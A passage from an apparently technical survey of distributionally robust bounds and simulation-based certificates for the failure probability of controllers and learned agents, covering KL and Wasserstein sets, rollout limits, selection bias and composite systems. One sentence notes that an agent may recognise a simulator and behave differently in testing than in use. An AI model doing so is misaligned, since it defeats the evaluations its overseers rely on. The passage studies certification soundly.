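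Cherenson and colleagues used unproven constants for their two most complex systems. They set $L = 2$ for a simulated racing car, based on 100 recorded laps, and $L = 50$ for a simulated F-16 fighter. A constant estimated from data can be too small if the laps do not include the situations in which the margin changes fastest. The bound is then too low, as with an incomplete search.

In simulation with realistic noise, the filter still raised the share of half laps that the car completed safely from 76% to 92%, and the share of safe F-16 flights from 40% to 88%, with 50 trials in each case. For the F-16, the filter allowed a failure probability of 5%, but 12% of flights failed, so the 5% was not a limit for the whole flight. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers each switching decision separately and assumes a verified backup controller, which the F-16 did not have.

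A filter of this kind also cannot certify rare failures in real time. For the racing car, it simulates 1,000 episodes for each of ten possible switching times. Even if no episode falls below the raised threshold, the upper limit on the failure probability is still 0.0046 after correcting for testing ten switching times. A limit of $10^{-6}$ would take about 4.6 million episodes per switching time.

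### Costs that are not simply pass or fail

Analysts may also want the worst-case average of a cost $V(x)$, such as repair costs or the distance by which a drone strays from its course. Xu (2013), in *Financial Portfolio Risk Management*, describes the method developed with Glasserman, which they call robust Monte Carlo. For a KL ball, the worst-case distribution gives each trajectory a likelihood ratio proportional to $e^{\theta V(x)}$, where a larger $\theta > 0$ corresponds to a larger radius. The analyst simulates $n$ episodes from the nominal model once and computes

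$$\hat m_i = \frac{e^{\theta V(x_i)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{\theta V(x_j)}}, \qquad \text{worst-case cost} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i V(x_i), \qquad \text{radius} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i \log \hat m_i.$$

Repeating the calculation for many values of $\theta$ gives the worst-case cost as a function of the radius, with no further simulation. If $V$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the method reproduces the two-valued likelihood ratio behind the KL bound.

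The average of a smooth cost is much less sensitive to model error than the probability of a rare failure. If the cost in the gust example is $X^2$, its average is 1 under the nominal model. In the worst case over a KL ball of radius 0.005, $X$ is still normal but has variance 1.15, so the average cost rises by 15%. Over the same ball, a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ can rise by a factor of 870.

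The analyst can also use the weights $\hat m_i$ to compute the mean of any other quantity, such as the gust, under the worst-case model. If that mean is implausible, Xu adds a constraint that holds it at a known value. Such constraints barely tighten the bound when failures are rare. For example, the worst-case distribution behind the KL bound of $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$ raises the mean of $X$ by only 0.004, so requiring a mean of exactly zero has little effect.

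Xu's method can also leave the distribution of one input unchanged. If engineers trust their model of sensor noise but not their model of wind, they simulate several wind trajectories for each draw of the noise and normalise the weights within each group of trajectories that share a draw. *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (Feng, 2019) extends the approach to any f-divergence and to losses that depend on the whole path of a process, as the loss over an episode usually does.

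The KL version requires the nominal average of $e^{\theta V}$ to be finite for some $\theta > 0$. If the cost $V$ has a power-law tail, that average is infinite and so is the worst-case cost. The simulation may not reveal this, because a finite sample always gives a finite estimate. For such costs, Xu replaces KL with a power divergence of order $\alpha > 1$, which requires $V$ to be positive and to have a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The likelihood ratio is then $(\theta(\alpha-1)V + c)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, where the constant $c$ makes its average 1. At $\alpha = 2$, the ratio rises linearly with the cost.

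Reweighting can only use the episodes that were simulated, so if the cost is zero except in a crash and no simulated episode crashes, the estimated worst-case cost is zero for every $\theta$. When costs are rare, the analyst has to draw the episodes by importance sampling and multiply each factor $e^{\theta V(x_i)}$ by the weight $w(x_i)$, in both the averages and the normalisation.

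## What the bound certifies about a learned agent

A distributionally robust bound on a failure probability holds only under specific conditions. If the gust controller completes 3 million simulated episodes without a failure, an analyst can certify with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.00087 under every gust distribution within a KL divergence of 0.005 from the nominal model. This certificate covers only the exact version of the controller tested, in the same simulator, over episodes of 100 time steps, and with the same definition of failure.

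The certificate describes a set of distributions and a simulator. A claim about real flights also needs evidence that the real gust distribution lies in the set and that the simulator is accurate. The 95% accounts only for sampling error in the simulated episodes, unless the radius has its own confidence level. It also applies to each certificate separately, so a company that issues 100 should expect up to five limits that are too low even for their own sets.

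### Guarantees from simulated rollouts

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, gave an early full treatment of such certificates for robots. They treat the simulator as a random number generator that returns one cost per rollout (one simulated episode), so the number of joints, the contact forces and the form of the controller drop out of the statistics. If $k$ of $n$ independent rollouts fail, their upper limit on the failure probability at confidence $1-\beta$ is

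$$\bar q = \max\{q : \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,q) \le k) \ge \beta\},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,q)$ is the number of failures in $n$ rollouts that each fail with probability $q$.

This limit assumes that the simulator reproduces reality exactly. To relax the assumption, they let the real cost distribution differ from the simulated one by a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of at most $\alpha$:

$$\sup_c \big\{F_{\text{sim}}(c) - F_{\text{real}}(c)\big\} \le \alpha,$$

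where $F(c)$ is the probability that the cost is at most $c$. Only a shift towards higher costs counts. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one by at most $\alpha$, and the robust limit is $\bar q + \alpha$. This is the total variation bound again, with the same floor: no number of rollouts can bring the limit below $\alpha$.

The experiments tested the limits on three standard simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: a running "half cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a swimmer. In each test, a controller ran 10,000 times to find the true value of a performance measure. The upper limit on that measure was then computed 1,000 times, each time from 100 fresh rollouts. At the chosen confidence of 80%, at least 800 of the 1,000 limits should be at or above the true value, and they were in every test. A robustness test changed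 the spread of the ant's starting positions and used values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.15. The limit kept its 80% confidence whenever the real failure probability exceeded the simulated one by no more than $\alpha$.

Another test used only ten rollouts to check whether a controller succeeds at least 70% of the time. A controller passes if it fails at most once. A controller that fails 30% of the time would pass about 15% of such tests, within the permitted 20%.

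The experiments confirm the statistics but don't help with choosing $\alpha$, because the experimenters knew how far they had moved the distribution. The conditions were also mild. The controllers were fixed sequences of 20 actions found by an optimiser, and the only randomness was in the robot's starting state. Even with no failures in 100 rollouts, the upper limit on the failure probability is 1.6% at 80% confidence.

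### Why a shift in costs belongs to one policy

The advantage of measuring the shift on costs is that $\alpha$ covers both a wrong model of friction and a wrong model of the wind, since either error changes the cost distribution. The disadvantage is that the cost distribution, and therefore $\alpha$, depends on the policy.

A value of $\alpha$ that is correct for one of the two gust controllers can be far too small for the other, even though they have the same $p_0$. Suppose each controller's cost is the sum that makes it fail, and every real gust has mean 0.05. The shifts cancel in the alternating sum, so the controller that fails on it has identical real and simulated cost distributions, and $\alpha = 0$ is correct. For the controller that fails on the plain sum, the smallest valid $\alpha$ is 0.20. An engineer who reused the first controller's $\alpha$ for the second would certify a failure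 probability of about $10^{-6}$, one tenth of the true value.

A set of disturbance distributions avoids this problem. A total variation ball of radius 0.20 around the nominal gusts limits the shift in cost to 0.20 for every controller, because no calculation on the gusts can increase the total variation distance between two gust models.

Estimating $\alpha$ also takes real runs of the policy in question. Even if 1,000 real runs matched the simulated cost distribution perfectly, sampling error means $\alpha$ could be as high as 0.039 at 95% confidence, by the inequality that Vincent and colleagues use for average costs. If none of those runs failed, counting failures would give an upper limit of 0.003 on the failure probability without a simulator. For rare failures, real runs are therefore more useful as direct tests than for calibrating $\alpha$.

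Lu and Yi place their sets on the environment's transition probabilities so that one certificate covers many policies. If every set contains the true probabilities, the worst-case calculation is valid for all policies in the class at once, including a policy chosen after seeing the data. The confidence level does not depend on the number of policies, which may be exponentially large.

In the power-grid example, which allows a 15% chance of overload, the method returned a policy for controlling a battery in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples per state and action. With 5,000 samples, it found the best permissible policy in all 60 trials. The method requires a finite list of states, a known limit on how many states can follow each one, and a simulator that can start from any state, so it does not yet apply to an agent that acts on camera images.

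### Certified levels in recent experiments

Cherenson and colleagues use the binomial limit from the rollout study but put the ambiguity set on the disturbances. In the simplest test of their safety filter, a simulated car that could not stop had to steer past two obstacles, with noise in both its motion and its perception of the obstacles. The filter kept the car safe in 24 of 25 runs, compared with 4 of 25 for an earlier version that did not account for random disturbances.

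The planner in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* accepts a path only if the worst-case collision probability stays below a limit at each time step. Its bounds are tight enough to be useful. In the narrowest test passage, with Gaussian noise, it found a path in 97% of trials, while two planners that rely on means and covariances found none. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) plans for a robot among moving obstacles and adds a second controller that corrects for errors in the model of the robot.

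| System | Wasserstein set | Allowed failure probability | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering past two obstacles | Order infinity, radius 0.1 | 10% per decision | 1 of 25 runs |
| Racing car, half a lap | Order infinity, radius 0.25 | 10% per decision | 4 of 50 runs |
| F-16 in a canyon | Order infinity, radius 1.0 | 5% per decision | 6 of 50 runs |
| Linear system with four state variables | Order 1, from $10^8$ samples | 1% per time step | 0 to 1% |
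| Drone with eight state variables | Order 1, from $10^8$ samples | 2% per time step | none |
| Robot among moving obstacles | Order 2 or higher, radius 0.02 to 0.04 | 5% per time step | 1 of 400 runs |

(The motion-planning paper prints 0.01 and 0.02 as required probabilities of safety, which makes sense only if they are allowed risks.)

The strictest level in the table is 1%, ten thousand times $10^{-6}$. The tests could not have confirmed a much lower level, since even 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of 6%. The controllers are all optimisers and feedback rules, not trained neural networks. The battery policy comes closest to a learned agent because an algorithm chose it from sampled data. The experiments therefore support the method for moderate risks and conventional controllers, while its use for rare failures of trained networks is supported only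 by the mathematics, provided its conditions hold.

### The same policy

Retraining changes the failure set, so the old estimate of $p_0$ no longer applies, although the evidence about the wind does.

To carry the old estimate over to the new policy, an engineer has to show that new failures, meaning episodes in which only the new policy fails, are very rare. If both policies face the same disturbance trajectories, the new $p_0$ is at most the old one plus the probability of a new failure. If new failures occur in one episode in 10,000, $p_0$ can rise from $10^{-6}$ to about $10^{-4}$, and the KL bound at radius 0.005 rises from 0.00087 to 0.0023. Ruling out new failures down to a level of $10^{-6}$ takes about 3 million paired episodes, as many as certifying the new policy from scratch. A regression test on a few thousand saved scenarios can catch mistakes, but it can't preserve a certificate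 of this kind.

An agent that keeps learning after release has no fixed policy. The certificate can still cover it if each simulated episode includes the learning and starts from the weights the agent was released with. The certificate then applies only to the agent's first episode in use, because later episodes start from weights that nobody tested.

Choosing the best of many policies using the same rollouts that certify it also invalidates the certificate, but less obviously. Vincent and colleagues explain why with an example of 100 identical policies, each tested on its own rollouts. The policy with the lowest upper limit merely had the luckiest rollouts, so its limit is too low more often than the stated confidence allows.

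A simulation showed this effect with a robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. Each of 20 plans was run 30 times, and the runs were used to compute an upper limit on the cost that 70% of the plan's runs stay below. The plan with the lowest limit was then chosen. Each limit was meant to hold with 80% confidence, but the chosen plan's limit was too low in more than 20% of 500 repetitions. To correct for the selection, each limit can be computed at the higher confidence $(1-\beta)^{1/m}$, where $1-\beta$ is the desired confidence and $m$ is the number of plans. For 20 plans and a desired confidence of 80%, this is 98.9%, and the chosen plan's limit then held with 80% confidence. If all plans share the same random draws, a slightly stricter correction applies.

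Training produces many more than 20 candidates. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 versions of a policy, all of which fail in 0.15% of episodes, and runs 3,000 episodes on each. About 11 versions will have no failures, and each of those gets a 95% upper limit of 0.1%, which is below the true failure rate. Correcting for 1,000 candidates raises the limit to 0.33%. At a KL radius of 0.005, the correction raises the worst-case bound from 0.56% to 1.05%, a modest increase that makes the bound valid.

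No such correction works when the developer also trained on the test episodes, because there is no sensible way to count the policies that training could have produced. The developer then needs fresh episodes that are used only to test the final policy. Lu and Yi build this step into a second algorithm, which checks the trained policy on new trajectories and returns no policy if the trained one fails.

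### The failure definition and the horizon

A certificate covers only what its definition of failure includes. In the tests on the simulated ant, success meant that its body stayed within a normal range of heights, so an ant that stood still would have passed. When Cherenson and colleagues lowered the allowed failure probability for their car to 1%, the filter kept the backup controller active the whole time, so the car circled away from the obstacles and never reached its goal. A developer who needs the agent to finish its task has to count not finishing as a failure or set a separate requirement for completion.

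The horizon matters because risk accumulates over episodes and time steps. A limit of 0.00087 per episode allows a probability of up to 0.87 that at least one of 1,000 episodes fails. For the linear system in the table, the planner's 1% limit applies at each time step, so the limits alone allow up to a 40% chance of collision along a 40-step path. Collisions were far rarer in simulation, but the guarantee does not cover that result.

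Repeated decisions make the problem worse for safety filters. Each time the filter reconsiders, it may accept a new plan with a fresh allowance for failure. Cherenson and colleagues ran the car 25 times at each of several allowed levels, with a radius of 0.01:

| Allowed failure probability per decision | Runs that were unsafe or left the filter without a valid plan |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% |
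| 50% | 88% |

Chance could explain the three bad runs in 25 at the 5% level, but not the 22 in 25 at the 50% level. Cherenson and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the whole run requires smaller allowances as time goes on. Smaller allowances make the filter more cautious, and at the 1% level it was already too cautious to finish the task.

### Errors in the dynamics

Choosing a different set of disturbance distributions cannot correct a simulator with the wrong physics. Suppose the simulator overstates the power of the gust controller's actuators, and the real controller fails when the sum of the gusts exceeds 30 rather than the simulated 47.53. Its failure probability is then 0.00135 even in nominal wind, which is above the certified bound of 0.00087.

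Hakobyan and colleagues measured how much such errors can matter. Their planner allows for uncertain obstacles but assumes simple robot dynamics. They ran it on a robot that matched those dynamics and on one with additional unknown forces and noise, 100 times for each of four routes. Failures include collisions, cases in which the planner found no permissible plan, and numerical breakdowns.

| Route | Dynamics as planned | Unknown forces | Unknown forces, with adaptive controller |
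|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 2% | 44% | 1% |

The adaptive controller predicts the robot's next state, attributes the prediction error to unknown forces and cancels them. A theorem then bounds the Wasserstein distance between the robot's real and nominal state distributions, and the planner adds this bound to the radius of its ambiguity set so that the set also covers errors in the physics. This works only if the unknown forces vary smoothly and act through the same channels as the robot's own controls.

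The experiment does not test the certified radius itself, because Hakobyan and colleagues used it as a starting point and then tuned it to balance caution and performance. Their planner used only 40 samples, so its estimate of the worst 5% of outcomes depended on about two of them.

For the F-16, Cherenson and colleagues fitted a polynomial model of the aerodynamic forces to simulator data and treated the differences between data and model as random disturbances. This covers errors that vary from moment to moment, but the polynomial may also understate a force every time the aircraft performs a particular manoeuvre. If the rollouts draw a new error at each step, the simulated errors partly cancel, whereas the real ones add up.

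### Agents that react and inputs that never occurred

Unlike wind, other drivers respond to the controller. If a new planner yields more readily, they may learn to cut in more often, in which case the disturbance distribution depends on the policy. Data recorded with the old planner or with human drivers may therefore not reflect how people will behave around the new planner.

A small change in behaviour can move the distribution outside a ball of typical radius. Suppose 2% of drivers cut in front of the old planner and 6% cut in front of the new one. The KL divergence for a single encounter is then 0.027, more than five times the radius of 0.005. When $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, a ball large enough to include this change gives a bound of 0.0037, and that covers only one encounter per episode.

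The analyst can instead put a model of the drivers' reactions into the simulator and treat only the remaining randomness as the disturbance. The reaction model is then part of the dynamics, and the radius does not cover errors in it. A per-step set lets the disturbance depend to some extent on what the agent has done, but its radius has to cover reactions to a policy that drivers have not yet encountered on the road. Hakobyan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that obstacles do not react to the robot, which is reasonable for falling rocks but doubtful for pedestrians.

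An agent may recognise a simulator and behave differently there than it does in use. Its failure set then differs between the two settings, and rollouts give information only about the failure set in testing.

Trained networks also meet inputs that the simulator never produces. If the simulator renders no fog, no distribution in a forward KL or chi-squared ball around it includes fog. A Wasserstein ball of finite order can include a little fog, but computing its bound requires the distance between a clear image and the nearest image on which the agent fails, and no practical method reliably computes that distance for a large network. A separate limit on the share of foggy episodes, like the one for storms, is easier to justify because weather records can support it.

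### Passing errors through a chain of components

A learned agent is often one part of a larger system, such as one where a camera feeds a perception network, the network feeds a planner and the planner controls the brakes. Different teams may have tested each part without anyone testing the whole system. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2023) derives a failure bound for the whole system from simulations of it and real measurements of its parts.

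The method has four steps and measures discrepancies mainly with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of a large family of functions under two distributions.

1. Run the simulated chain and record the signals that pass between components.
2. Estimate the discrepancy between the simulated inputs to the chain and a sample of real inputs.
3. For each component in turn, give weights to its real measurements. The weighted inputs must stay within the discrepancy already found, and subject to that, the weights make the outputs as different as possible from the simulated outputs. The resulting output discrepancy becomes the input limit for the next component.
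4. Among all final output distributions within the last limit, find the largest probability of exceeding the failure threshold.

The tests used eight benchmark problems with one to five components, each with a true failure probability of 1%, and compared the method with a 95% binomial limit that assumes the simulator is accurate. The table gives the share of 40 runs in which each bound was too low.

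| | Propagated bound | Binomial limit from simulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs and models | 5% | 0% |
| Correct inputs, wrong models | 0% | 22.5% |
| Wrong inputs, correct models | 0% | 67.5% |
| Wrong inputs and models | 0% | 67.5% |

The propagated bounds were reliable but often very high. When the true failure probability was 1%, their averages ranged from 1.1% to 93%. Reeb and colleagues concede that these values are larger than safety applications typically require. The guarantee also requires real measurements that cover every input a component will receive. Because the worst case in the third step can use only recorded measurements, gaps in the record can make the bound too low. The main optimisation handles only about 1,000 measurements per component, far too few to provide information about failures with a probability of $10^{-6}$.

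The method is useful for software that changes often, because a developer who replaces only the planner can keep the real measurements of the camera and brakes and needs new ones only for the planner. But the method models signals as flowing in one direction, while a vehicle's braking changes what its camera records next. Reeb and colleagues leave such feedback loops to future work, so the method suits a perception system tested on recorded images better than a vehicle that acts on its camera images.

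### The case for and against relying on the bounds

Developers can use the bounds to rank policies, where the exact numbers matter less. At a common radius, f-divergence bounds give the same ranking as the simulated failure rate $p_0$. Wasserstein bounds can separate controllers with the same $p_0$, but their ranking can reverse under another metric. A ranking is trustworthy when it holds under every metric that engineers consider reasonable.

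The bounds also show that some estimates are fragile. If a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ can rise to 0.00087 within a KL radius of 0.005, that is a reason not to quote the original number alone. However, a KL ball of that radius allows the same increase for every one-in-a-million estimate, so the warning, though correct, is not specific to the agent. Computing the failure probability under specific errors, such as a slight correlation between gusts, is more informative.

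A third use of the bound is to show which disturbances matter. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball identifies ordinary episodes that a small change would turn into failures, and engineers can examine those episodes one by one. An ordinary search for failures can also find these episodes, without any ambiguity set, but it does not show how much a modelling error could raise the failure probability by turning them into failures.

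The main argument against the bounds is that an unjustified radius gives false assurance. A bound is called "certified" whether its radius came from data or from tuning. The F-16 failed in 12% of flights, so someone who saw only the 5% that the bound allowed would have been badly misled.

Defenders can reply that reporting $p_0$ alone amounts to choosing a radius of zero, which has even less support. The experiments on composite systems support this reply, since the limit from simulation alone was too low in two thirds of runs when the inputs were wrong. This is a good argument against trusting a single model, but it does not justify any particular positive radius. An analyst who has no evidence for one can still report the largest radius at which the agent meets its target, without making any claim about the real environment.

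The harm done by a wrong radius depends on what follows the certificate. Reeb and colleagues suggest using their bound as a safeguard before expensive real-world testing. If the bound is too low in that setting, the developer loses time when the system fails its road tests. If the certificate replaces those tests, an accident may be the first sign of the error.
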